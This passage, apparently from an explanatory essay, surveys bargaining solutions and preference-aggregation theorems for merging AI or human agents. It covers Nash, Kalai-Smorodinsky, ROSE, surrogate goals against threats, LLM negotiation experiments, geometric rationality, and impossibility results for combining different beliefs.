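Normalisation can leave an agent worse off than if it had refused to merge. If Alice could get 0.8 tonnes on her own, she would turn down a merger that gave her 0.75. Bargaining solutions avoid this by measuring each agent's utility from the disagreement point.

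The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known one in 1950. Let A₀ and B₀ be Alice's and Bob's utilities at the disagreement point. Among the outcomes that leave neither of them worse off than this, the Nash solution is the one that maximises the product of their gains:

(A − A₀) × (B − B₀).

Nash proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, provided that the agents can also choose lotteries between outcomes:

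- Pareto optimality: the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both agents gain the same amount.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero point or unit of either agent's utility doesn't change the outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the agents would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

Scale invariance means Alice's trick of multiplying her utility by 10 doesn't change the outcome. Every product becomes ten times larger, so the same split still has the largest product. In the grain problem, x × √(1 − x) is largest when x is two thirds.

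Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity and proved that the resulting four axioms also lead to a unique solution for two agents. Suppose new options raise the most that Bob can get at each level of Alice's utility, but leave the range of her possible utilities unchanged. Monotonicity requires that Bob does not end up worse off.

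If A⁺ is the most that Alice can get without pushing Bob below his disagreement point, and B⁺ is the most that Bob can get without doing the same to her, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the point on the Pareto frontier where

(A − A₀) / (A⁺ − A₀) = (B − B₀) / (B⁺ − B₀).

Both agents therefore get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In the grain problem this means x = √(1 − x), which gives each of them a utility of 0.618.

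Which solution seems fairer depends on the example. Suppose Alice and Bob value grain in proportion to its weight, so both solutions give them half a tonne each. Alice then discovers that her barn only holds half a tonne. The Nash solution doesn't change, because her share still fits. But her largest possible gain has halved, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution cuts her share to a third of a tonne, and she might reasonably complain that this is unfair.

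Bob can complain about the Nash solution in another case. Suppose the merged agent can follow any of three plans, or choose between them at random. The first is worth 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob, the second is worth 0.75 to each, and the third is worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both pick the second plan. Then someone thinks of a fourth plan, worth 1 to Alice and 0.7 to Bob. The Nash solution switches to it, so Bob drops from 0.75 to 0.7 even though the new plan only widened his opportunities. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution mixes the new plan with Bob's favourite, so that each of them gets about 0.77.

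Normalisation can also start from the disagreement point. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) gives each agent 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at the best available outcome, then maximises the sum. It derives this rule from scale invariance, Pareto optimality, weaker forms of Nash's other two axioms, and two further conditions requiring that randomising between options neither benefits nor harms the group. In the grain problem, the rule gives the same result as range normalisation because the disagreement point is also each agent's worst outcome.

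| Method | Alice's share and utility | Bob's utility | Weights that give the same split (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range normalisation | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| Nash solution | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.464, 0.536 |
| Variance normalisation, all splits equally likely | 0.625 | 0.612 | 0.449, 0.551 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.447, 0.553 |

Alice gets more than half the grain under every method, because Bob gets so much of his utility from the first few kilograms. The Nash solution gives her less than the normalised sum does and more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, credits Cao with showing in 1982 that the Nash solution always lies between the other two. For two agents, it also lies between the outcome with the largest plain sum of gains and the one where both gain equally.

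Rachmilevitch shows that this second pattern can fail with three agents. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are dividing a tonne of grain, which is worth 10 to Alice, 5 to Bob and 1 to Carol, and each one's utility is proportional to the amount they get. Giving Alice everything maximizes the sum of their utilities, and equalizing their gains gives each a utility of about 0.77. The Nash solution gives each of them a third of a tonne, which is worth 1.67 to Bob, more than the 0 or 0.77 he gets under the other two.

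### Bargaining once and then maximising

Alice and Bob can use a bargaining solution to choose the weights and then build a merged agent that maximises the weighted sum of their utilities. This works because the solution lies on the Pareto frontier, so some pair of weights gives it the highest sum.

For the Nash solution, each agent's weight is 1 divided by its gain. Alice gains 0.667, so her weight is 1.5, and Bob gains 0.577, so his is 1.73. The merged agent then maximises

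1.5 × x + 1.73 × √(1 − x).

Giving Alice slightly more raises this sum by 1.5 per tonne, and giving Bob slightly more raises it by 1.73 / (2√(1 − x)) per tonne. The two rates are equal when x is two thirds, so the merged agent picks the Nash split without multiplying the two utilities together. If Alice had multiplied her utility by 10, her gain would have been 6.67 and her weight 0.15, so the change would cancel out.

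With these weights, Alice's gain and Bob's gain both count for 1. Rachmilevitch traces this property to the economist Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1969 that, with the right choice of units, the Nash solution is the outcome that both maximises the sum and equalises the gains. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) claims more broadly that many of the standard ways of combining expected utilities amount to adding them up and differ only in their choice of unit.

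Weights alone can't determine the chosen point if the frontier is straight there. This is the case for Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs if each one's utility is its share of the universe, so the merged agent's instructions would have to specify how to divide the universe.

These bargaining solutions also recommend the 60–40 division only if a war would destroy nothing. Suppose a war would destroy half of the universe's resources. The paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning what remains, so its disagreement point is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the thumbtack AI's is 0.2. Avoiding the war saves 0.5. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both split this equally, so the AIs get 0.55 and 0.45. If a war would destroy everything, both disagreement points are 0, and the AIs get half each.

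### Threats

Because the disagreement point affects the outcome, an agent can gain by making that point worse for the other agent. Suppose Alice's favourite plan is worth 10 to her and 2 to Bob, while Bob's favourite is worth 2 to her and 10 to him. The merged agent can choose between the plans at random, and Alice's and Bob's expected utilities add up to 12 whatever the odds. Without a merger, each of them gets 1. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give them 6 each.

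Bob then builds a weapon and says he will use it if the talks fail, which would leave Alice with −3. The Nash solution now gives Alice 4 and Bob 8, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her 5.3 and him 6.7. Peitler's rule ranked all the mixtures equally before the threat. Now Alice's possible gain is 13 and Bob's is 9, so a unit of her utility counts for less than a unit of his, and the rule picks Bob's favourite plan, an even larger shift than under the other two solutions. Bob benefits without using the weapon, so Alice has a reason to build one too. They could agree to bargain from the disagreement point before anyone built weapons, but Bob would have to accept a smaller share.

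The LessWrong writer Diffractor proposed a solution that is more resistant to threats, called ROSE, for "random-order surplus extraction". The agents imagine tossing a coin to decide who goes first. The winner assumes that the other agent will respond in its own best interests, and gives it just enough utility to make it cooperate. The other agent then claims any further gains that the two can make together. The ROSE value is the average of the results for the two orders. If Alice goes first, she gains nothing by destroying some of Bob's utility regardless of what he does. She can give him less, but there is less to share, and the two effects cancel out.

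In a bargaining problem, each agent starts by claiming the most it could get without pushing the other below its disagreement point, which is A⁺ for Alice and B⁺ for Bob. They then make equal concessions:

a × (A⁺ − A) = b × (B⁺ − B),

where a and b are the weights for which the chosen outcome has the highest weighted sum. The Nash solution uses the same kind of weights but equalises the gains from the disagreement point, so that a × (A − A₀) = b × (B − B₀).

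Bob's weapon doesn't change either claim. The most Alice or Bob can get from any plan is 10, with or without the threat, so each of them concedes 4 and gets 6. In the grain problem, ROSE gives Alice 0.556 of a tonne, which is less than any of the other methods gives her, and Bob a utility of 0.667. Both do better than if they tossed a coin for the whole tonne, which would give each of them an expected utility of 0.5. Diffractor showed that a ROSE outcome is always at least as good for both agents as a coin toss, if the winner of the toss has to respect the loser's disagreement point. The Nash solution doesn't guarantee this.

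But ROSE gives up some useful properties:

- There may be several ROSE points, and Alice and Bob may prefer different ones. Diffractor suggested that they bargain again over which to choose, and repeat this until the difference is tiny. Readers objected that a stubborn agent could hold out in every round. Diffractor also had no proof that every game has a ROSE point.
- Losing a good fallback can still hurt. Suppose Alice could keep 0.4 tonnes of grain without a merger. This limits what Bob can claim, and ROSE gives her 0.73. If she loses the fallback, her share drops to 0.56. Under the Nash solution it would drop by less, from 0.80 to 0.67.
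- Conditional threats still work. An agent can threaten to punish every response except the one it wants. Diffractor argued that this pays in proportion to what the agent gets out of the threat, and not to how much damage it could do.
- It can underpay an agent that helps others. Suppose a baker has a loaf that nobody but Alice wants, and can either give it to her or throw it away. If all she can do is pay, ROSE has her pay him a cent, because that is enough to make him hand it over.

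Another approach is to make threats less harmful when someone carries them out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent withdraws from a market. Bob could give the agent a surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning $100, which it cares about as much as preventing the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she goes ahead, Bob's business is unharmed. This approach requires Alice to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal, and it doesn't reduce the share she can extract.

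Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios to test whether language models would respond to a surrogate threat as they would to an ordinary one. Explaining the goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning the model on its responses to ordinary threats worked much better. So did using separate prompts to have a model detect the surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation. This last method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model.

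If Bob's agent had a surrogate goal of stopping people from burning money and added its whole utility function to the sum, the merged agent might spend resources on that goal, even though nobody wanted that in the first place. To avoid this, the agents would have to remove the surrogate goal before merging.

### How AI agents bargain now

The solutions so far assume that the agents know each other's utilities and reach agreement immediately. Neither condition holds in experiments where language models negotiate prices and contracts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), pairs of models negotiated supply contracts with private information. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time and obtained 95.4% of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a calculated benchmark of rational bargainers. After accounting for delay, they kept 66.2% of the gains,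 while the benchmark kept 96.4%. Agents that trade repeatedly would lose some of the gains to delay in each negotiation, whereas a merger needs only one negotiation.

Agents can also reach similar totals by bargaining in different ways. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared humans, language models and Bayesian agents, programs that update probabilities and maximise expected gains. The Bayesian agents bargained aggressively and often rejected offers. Humans made concessions for fairness, and the language models accepted most offers. An agent that accepts most offers will close many deals, but it may get a low weight in a merger.

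*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses the Nash solution to measure how well language models bargain. A model playing the buyer has a secret maximum price, another playing the seller has a secret minimum, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the seller would accept $4,000 and the buyer would pay $6,000, the Nash price is $5,000, which splits the $2,000 gain equally. Any price between the limits produces the same total gain, so researchers compare the agreed price with $5,000 to see which model bargained better.

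A mediator that can't obtain the agents' utilities may still be able to find out which changes they would like. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) studies a mediator that knows only the direction in which each agent would most like to move from the current proposal. The mediator can estimate these directions by asking the agents to compare nearby proposals, and stretching an agent's utility scale doesn't change them. The directions don't help it divide a tonne of grain, because at any split Alice wants more for herself and Bob wants less for her. When there are several goods to divide, the directions also show which goods each agent wants most, and the mediator can use that information.

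## What if the agents want a fair share or a coin toss?

Agents can bargain their way to an outcome that weights alone don't determine. Dai worked through such a case in September 2008, two months after proposing mergers. One AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if, for example, they fight a ruinous war or each convert half of the universe.

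Dai supposed only that one goal would be slightly easier to reach than the other. Let us say a merged agent with both AIs' resources has a 0.95 chance of success if it tries to make paperclips and a 0.94 chance if it tries to make staples.

| Merged agent's plan | Paperclip AI's expected utility | Staple AI's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Make staples | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
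| Convert half of the universe to each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin and make what the winner wants | 0.475 | 0.47 | 0.945 |

With equal weights, the merged agent always makes paperclips. The staple AI can predict this, so it refuses to merge. But both AIs could accept the coin toss. If a war would give each a 30% chance of reaching its target, both would do better with the toss, or with any biased coin that gives staples between a 32% and a 68% chance of winning.

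Other weights don't solve the problem. If the paperclip AI's weight is 0.94 and the staple AI's is 0.95, making paperclips scores 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.893, and so do making staples and tossing the coin. The merged agent is then indifferent, so it may toss the coin or just make paperclips. If it later finds that the chance of success with staples is 0.93 rather than 0.94, it makes paperclips. No weights can make it strictly prefer the toss, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of its outcomes' utilities, which can't exceed the highest of them.

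The AIs' difficulty arises because they know which goal is easier to achieve. Suppose instead that one goal will turn out to have a 0.95 chance of success and the other 0.94, but each AI thinks its own goal is equally likely to be the easier or the harder one. An agent that weights the two goals equally then gives each AI an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, slightly more than the 0.4725 that each would expect from a fair coin toss, so both would agree to build that agent.

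Dai concluded that standard decision theory was made to guide individuals, but an AI may have to represent a group, because it came from a merger or because its designers built it to serve many people. On this view, we shouldn't expect such an AI to obey the usual axioms.

### Three ways to merge over cake

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, used a similar example in 2025 to argue that weighted sums are too inflexible. His Alice and Bob value each extra cake as much as the last one, so their frontier is straight. A weighted sum can therefore only produce a merged agent that gives Alice all the cakes, gives Bob all of them or, if the weights are equal, doesn't care who gets them.

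Neither Alice nor Bob would accept a merged agent that gives the other everything. An agent that is indifferent to how the cakes are divided might split them evenly, but a tiny incentive could sway it. Suppose it has 100 cakes, and a baker who likes Alice offers one more if she gets them all. The merged agent accepts, because 101 cakes for Alice score more than any division of 100.

Ngo traced the problem to the lack of a way to respect Alice's and Bob's interests separately once they have merged. They might want the merged agent to value fairness between them, but they can't give it that value if its goal has to be a weighted sum of their two utility functions.

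### Tossing the coin before merging

When Dai's example came up again on LessWrong, a reader suggested that the two AIs hand over their power, toss a coin they both trust, and build an AI that maximises the winner's utility function. The new AI is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. The original AIs don't break any axioms either, since each would rather win outright and accepts the toss only as a compromise. The geometric argument for weighted sums already allows for such a toss.

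A weighted coin can reach any point on a straight part of the frontier. If the straight part ends in corners, as it does here, the winner's agent can have weights that make only the winner's corner optimal. If the frontier instead curves away smoothly at the ends, any weights that make an end point optimal also make the whole straight part optimal, so the AIs would have to settle for weights that lead to a point very close to the end.

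Ngo objected that the loser of the toss has a strong incentive to back out, because it gains nothing by keeping the agreement. This is a serious problem if the loser still has its resources after the toss. With joint construction, the AIs can avoid it by handing all their resources to the successor first, so that if the staple AI loses, it has nothing left to fight with. Another reader described a successor whose program begins with the toss and then commits it permanently to one of the two goals.

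Ngo answered that he had a different setting in mind, in which agents can't build whatever successor they like and must make decisions through existing agents. For example, a married couple who each take charge of some decisions may act inconsistently, which wastes opportunities. One of them could make every decision and promise to take the other's wishes into account, but the other would have little reason to trust the promise. Ngo would rather have agents agree on a procedure that each does best by following, even if it is sometimes inefficient.

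### Are real frontiers straight?

Several readers thought Ngo's example was unusual. One argued that most agents have more complicated preferences than a constant value for each cake, so their frontier is curved and the merger needs no coin toss. This happens when Alice and Bob divide grain and have square-root utilities.

A slight curve may not help much, though. Suppose that Alice's utility is x^0.9, where x is her share of the grain, and Bob's is (1 − x)^0.9. The best split then satisfies

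x / (1 − x) = (w / (1 − w))¹⁰,

where w is Alice's weight. Equal weights still divide the grain in half, but raising her weight from 0.50 to 0.55 raises her share to 88%. With square roots, the same change would raise it only to 60%. The merged agent has a single best split in both cases, but on the nearly straight frontier a small error in the weights almost ruins Bob.

Dai's AIs have a straight frontier for another reason. Their targets are all-or-nothing, so no division of the universe gives both of them anything. The frontier could curve only if both AIs' goals could be partly satisfied at the same time.

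Another reader argued that agents with truly linear utilities shouldn't mind getting nothing in some cases. If Alice values each cake equally, she should accept a deal that gives her slightly more than twice as many cakes half the time and none otherwise. The merged agent can offer such deals by giving all the cake to whoever is easier to provide for.

For example, suppose the merged agent has enough ingredients for 120 cakes of the kind one person likes or 100 of the kind the other likes, and Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the one whose cakes take fewer ingredients. If the agent always splits the ingredients evenly, each person gets 60 or 50 cakes, for an average of 55. If it always makes only the cakes that take fewer ingredients, each person gets 120 or none, for an average of 60. Both should prefer the second policy before they know whose cakes those are.

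Ngo accepted the calculation but said the deal fails under slightly less ideal conditions. Alice and Bob would have a reason to misstate how expensive their cakes are. Whoever learned that no more cake was coming would want to leave. Outsiders could also take advantage of the merged agent, as the baker did. Joint construction removes the option of leaving, but it doesn't stop the baker. Alice and Bob could protect themselves by fixing each person's share of the ingredients in advance, though each would lose five cakes on average. That may be worthwhile if they can't foresee who will try to influence their successor.

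### Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond made a more basic objection to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. Suppose Alice and Bob's society has one indivisible good, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. If they have equal weights, giving it to Alice, giving it to Bob and tossing a fair coin all score the same. Diamond thought the society should strictly prefer the toss, because it gives them both a fair chance.

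Under the independence axiom, a society that is indifferent between giving the good to Alice and giving it to Bob cannot prefer a coin toss. It must remain indifferent when we mix each option, at even odds, with giving the good to Alice. The first mixture gives it to Alice for certain, and the second is the coin toss. Diamond therefore rejected the axiom for societies, though he accepted it for individuals.

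Diamond's society differs from an agent who enjoys risk because it prefers the toss to either of its possible results. Alice would enjoy risk if her utility were the square of her share of a cake. She would prefer a toss for the whole cake, worth 0.5, to half a cake for certain, worth 0.25, but she would still prefer the whole cake for certain to the toss.

A common reply is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Alice getting the good after a fair toss could count as a different outcome from Alice getting it because somebody favoured her. A society that values the fair procedure then obeys the axiom. But if outcomes may include how the agent made its decision, the axioms rule out almost no behaviour.

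The reply also conflicts with unanimity unless Alice or Bob cares about procedures. If they care only about who gets the good, both are indifferent between Alice winning it in a toss and Alice being given it. Harsanyi's unanimity assumption then requires the merged agent to be indifferent too. The weighted sum can include fairness only if at least one of the original agents already values it, and an AI that wants only paperclips does not value fairness.

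### Multiplying expected utilities

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the axiom in a 2022 series of posts on what he called geometric rationality. A geometrically rational agent evaluates each option by taking the geometric average of the parties' expected utilities. With two parties of equal weight, it picks the option with the highest product. The Nash solution uses the same product of gains to choose a bargain, but Garrabrant's agent keeps using it to make decisions.

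In Dai's example, making paperclips scores 0.95 × 0 = 0 and making staples scores 0 × 0.94 = 0. The coin toss scores 0.475 × 0.47 = 0.223, so the agent strictly prefers it.

The order of the calculation matters. An agent that multiplied the utilities within each outcome and then averaged the products would score the toss 0, since one AI always ends up with nothing. It could then choose an option that is worse for both parties, as with the stale cake and the fresh one. An agent that averages each party's utility before multiplying avoids this, because if one lottery gives both parties a higher expected utility than another, its product is also higher.

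The product also depends on where each utility scale has its zero. If we add 10 to all the paperclip AI's utilities, its preferences stay the same, but making staples now scores 10 × 0.94 = 9.4 and the toss scores 10.475 × 0.47 = 4.9, so the merged agent makes staples every time. The parties therefore have to agree on a zero point, such as what each of them would get without a merger.

Garrabrant's example of breaking independence is a married couple choosing a home for life. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, where he would be much happier and Alice would be about as happy as in Boston. Garrabrant gave no utilities, but these numbers fit the story: Atlanta is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, Boston is worth 2 to her and 4 to him, and California is worth 2 to her and 10 to him.

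| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta (no job in prospect) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston (no job in prospect) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California if Bob gets the offer, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if Bob gets the offer, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

The couple would choose Boston if there were no prospect of a job in California, but with the job possible, they plan to go to Atlanta if it falls through. Bob does so well if they move to California that Alice gets her way if they don't. The independence axiom forbids this switch from Boston to Atlanta, because both plans include the same 80% chance of California.

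One reader pointed out that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave them both better off. Garrabrant agreed that Alice and Bob should maximise a sum of their utilities if they could freely transfer utility at a fixed rate. He had used the example of where to spend the rest of their lives because it would be hard to compensate someone for that.

### What stops the agent from tossing again?

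Suppose Dai's two AIs have merged into an agent that maximises the product. It tosses the coin, and paperclips win. Making paperclips now gives the staple AI nothing, so that option scores 0, while another toss scores 0.223. If the agent evaluates its options afresh after every toss, it keeps tossing and never makes anything.

The agent can avoid repeated tosses by choosing a whole plan before the first toss and sticking to it, because a second toss never helps when judged from the start. Tossing once and obeying the result scores 0.223. Always tossing a second time scores the same, or less if each toss carries even a tiny penalty. Tossing again only if paperclips win cuts their chance of being chosen to a quarter, and the score falls to 0.2375 × 0.705 = 0.167.

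Garrabrant's couple also need to stick to their plan. If Bob doesn't get the job and they forget the plan, they will compare Atlanta and Boston as if California had never been possible, and choose Boston. Someone could charge them a small fee to change their plan from Boston to Atlanta before the employer replies, and another fee to change back afterwards. They would have paid twice to end up where they started, which economists call a money pump. Garrabrant answered that the couple would refuse the second trade. They would be updateless, meaning they would keep following the plan that looked best before they heard the news.

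*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that argues against the axiom, explains a theorem that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. The theorem shows that dynamic consistency (carrying out one's plans) and consequentialism (here, choosing only by what is still possible) together imply independence, so agents who violate independence must give up at least one of them. The couple give up consequentialism, because they keep to their plan but let a job that Bob can no longer get affect where they live.

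The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, which he called resolute choice, in 1990. *On The Independence Axiom* also discusses sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what it will want later and plans around it. A sophisticated agent also avoids money pumps, but it may have to accept a worse plan. In Dai's example, it would foresee that it would not obey the coin. Its best move would be to follow the reader's proposal and give up control before the toss, by setting up a machine that tosses the coin and builds an AI to maximise the winner's utility function.

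An agent that maximises the product of utilities but can't commit to a policy in advance may leave everyone it serves worse off. Suppose a coin toss favours either Alice or Bob, and the merged agent can then give them 10 each, or 16 to the favoured one and 5 to the other. After the toss, it gives them 10 each, because 10 × 10 = 100 is more than 16 × 5 = 80. Before the toss, both would prefer that it always chose the unequal option, which gives each of them an expected utility of 10.5. An agent that maximised the sum would choose that option every time without needing to commit in advance.

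### Must a merged agent obey the independence axiom?

The debate over the independence axiom began with individuals. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, the standard objection is that some preferences that seem rational violate the axiom, including those in Allais's lotteries. *On The Independence Axiom* defends such choices by arguing that a person can sensibly take more risk when they have no guaranteed prize to lose. It compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before they found consistent geometries without it.

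The essay also lists several theories of choice that weaken the axiom, and takes their number as a sign that it is too strong. Their number is weak evidence about what a merged agent should do, since some of these theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, aim to describe how people choose. Hammond's theorem is more useful because it shows that an agent can safely drop the axiom only if it can keep to a plan. Keeping to a plan may be easier for an AI whose code fixes its plan than for a married couple.

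However, the agent has less need to drop the axiom once it has committed itself. Weights can be chosen to give the plan with the highest product the top score, just as they can for the Nash solution. For the couple's plan, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 8.2 to 2.2. If the job falls through, Atlanta scores 8.2 × 3 + 2.2 × 1 = 26.8 and Boston scores 8.2 × 2 + 2.2 × 4 = 25.2, so a merged agent with these weights moves to Atlanta without breaking any axiom. For Dai's AIs, the same method gives weights of 0.94 and 0.95, which leave the merged agent indifferent, so the AIs would have to add the coin toss to its instructions.

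The prospect of the job therefore affects the weights the couple set when they bargain. If they waited until they knew that Bob hadn't got the job, the ratio would be 4 to 2 and they would go to Boston. Garrabrant suggested that even a couple who had never discussed the matter could follow the plan they would have made earlier, but it is unclear how far back they should go. The handover is a natural starting point for agents that merge, though they may disagree about when it should happen. Alice would want to sign before the employer replies, but Bob would rather wait, because then they would move to California if he gets the job and to Boston if he doesn't.

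## What if the agents hold different beliefs?

Dai's paperclip and staple AIs wanted different things, but they agreed on which goal was easier to reach. Two AIs with different priors may disagree about that too. When Dai proposed mergers in July 2008, Dai suggested handling this case by combining the priors in the same way as the utility functions. By September, Dai had found an example in which two AIs would refuse to merge on those terms.

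Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. The next day, they can try to open it for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of $1 at 2 units. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but because their priors differ, they have different combinations in mind. An AI that tries its own guess expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units, which is more than the 2 it would get by using the dollar elsewhere. If they merge into an agent that averages their priors, it gives each guess a probability of 0.45. Trying either guess is then worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units, so the merged agent tries neither. Both AIs foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

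Dai didn't specify who gets the contents or the saved money, and the example depends on it. Let us assume that each AI wants the contents for itself, pays for its own guess, and gets the contents only if that guess opens the safe. If nobody tries the lock, each AI spends its dollar on its own goals. If each AI also thinks the other's guess is almost certainly wrong, it expects 2.7 from acting alone and 2 from merging.

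If the AIs had the same goal and didn't mind which of them got the contents or kept the dollars, neither would have a reason to refuse. Each would regard the other's attempt as a waste of $1. Either AI would value the two attempts at about 2.7 in total, and leaving the safe alone at 4, because that would save both dollars. Both would therefore prefer a merged agent that tried neither combination to trying one each.

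With separate goals, no other average of the priors helps. A guess is worth trying only if its probability is above two thirds, and since at most one combination is right, no single set of probabilities can put both guesses above two thirds. Changing the weights on the utilities doesn't help either, because the same AI bears the loss and gets the gain from an attempt.

### Averaging beliefs and utilities separately

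Economists had already proved a more general result. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, looked for a procedure that turns the beliefs and utilities of a group's members into beliefs and utilities for the group. They assumed that:

- the group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities;
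- if all the members give an event the same probability, so does the group;
- the group's decisions are always Pareto-optimal.

They proved that the only procedures of this kind are dictatorial about beliefs, meaning that the group takes its probabilities from one member and ignores what the others believe.

Suppose Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Before the cake arrives, the robot can promise Alice a treat worth 1 unit if it is red or a treat worth 5 units if it is green. Alice prefers the first promise, because she expects 0.9 units from it and 0.5 from the second. Bob doesn't care about Alice's treats, so unanimity requires the robot to prefer the first promise too, which it will do only if it thinks red is more than five times as likely as green. If the robot then offers Bob the same choice with the colours swapped, it has to think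 green is more than five times as likely as red. No single set of probabilities can meet both requirements, so the robot can use one set only if it gives Alice or Bob a weight of zero.

Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed that the group handles beliefs and utilities separately. Mongin (1995) dropped this assumption in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*. He took a fixed set of people, each with a prior and a utility function, and asked whether a merged agent with a single prior and utility function could respect their unanimous preferences. He showed that the merged agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs and its prior a weighted average of theirs, and that these two requirements usually conflict. When they do, only a dictatorship meets both under the weaker forms of unanimity, and no merged agent meets both under Strong Pareto.

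In an earlier version of the article, Mongin (1993) also described the exceptions. If the agents have the same beliefs, they can add their utilities as in Harsanyi's theorem. If they have the same utilities, they can average their beliefs, as the two AIs could if they shared a goal. Other exceptions arise when the agents' beliefs or utilities overlap in a suitable way. For example, suppose that two AIs want paperclips and two want thumbtacks, and that in each pair one AI expects a rich seam of ore and the other a poor one. Every combination of belief and goal then appears exactly once. Adding up the four AIs' expected utilities gives the same ranking of policies as averaging their priors and adding their utilities, so the merger works, as it would not for two agents who disagree about both facts and goals.

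### The cake bet

Critch and Russell avoid the problem by letting the merged agent use two sets of beliefs. Their main example is the cake from earlier, with half worth 20 and a whole one 30, but Alice and Bob now have the beliefs about colour described above. Neither cares about the colour itself, but a policy of giving a red cake to Alice and a green cake to Bob lets them bet on it. This policy was wasteful when they both thought the colours equally likely. Now Alice is 90% sure that she will get the cake, so she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob also expects 27, while cutting every cake in half would give each of them only 20.

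A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. By then the colour makes no difference to how much Alice and Bob enjoy the cake, so the robot's decision depends only on the weights:

| Alice's fixed weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below one third | Gives all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly one third | Gives all to Bob or cuts the cake | At most 20 | At least 20 |
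| Between one third and two thirds | Cuts the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly two thirds | Gives all to Alice or cuts the cake | At least 20 | At most 20 |
| Above two thirds | Gives all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

Whatever the weights, at least one of them expects 20 or less, even if the robot breaks the ties at one third and two thirds according to the colour. If Alice's weight is two thirds, for example, the robot could give her all of a red cake and cut a green one. She would expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, but Bob would expect 0.9 × 20 = 18.

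The Polytope Lemma still holds, because its weights apply to whole policies, which Alice and Bob each evaluate with their own prior before the cake arrives. With equal weights, the bet scores 27 and always cutting the cake scores 20. The robot with fixed weights fails because it reapplies them after seeing the colour, when nobody is uncertain any more and the loser no longer favours the bet.

### How the weights shift

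Critch and Russell's main theorem describes how a Pareto-optimal agent must weigh its owners' interests as it learns. Suppose that Alice starts with weight a and Bob with weight b. At each step, the agent chooses the action that maximises

a × P_A × (Alice's expected utility) + b × P_B × (Bob's expected utility).

P_A is the probability Alice's prior assigned to everything the agent has observed so far, given the actions it took, and P_B is the same for Bob's prior. The agent calculates Alice's expected utility using her beliefs, updated on the same observations, and Bob's using his. If Alice and Bob share a prior, P_A and P_B are always equal, so the ratio of the weights never changes and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

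Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of one half each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, cutting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If the cake is green, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and Bob gets it.

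The robot makes this bet only when the disagreement is large enough. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, a red cake would raise Alice's weight only to 0.6, and the robot would still cut the cake. Both would prefer that to the bet, which would be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each. The starting weights matter less here. With 90% confidence on each side, the robot makes the same bet whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11.

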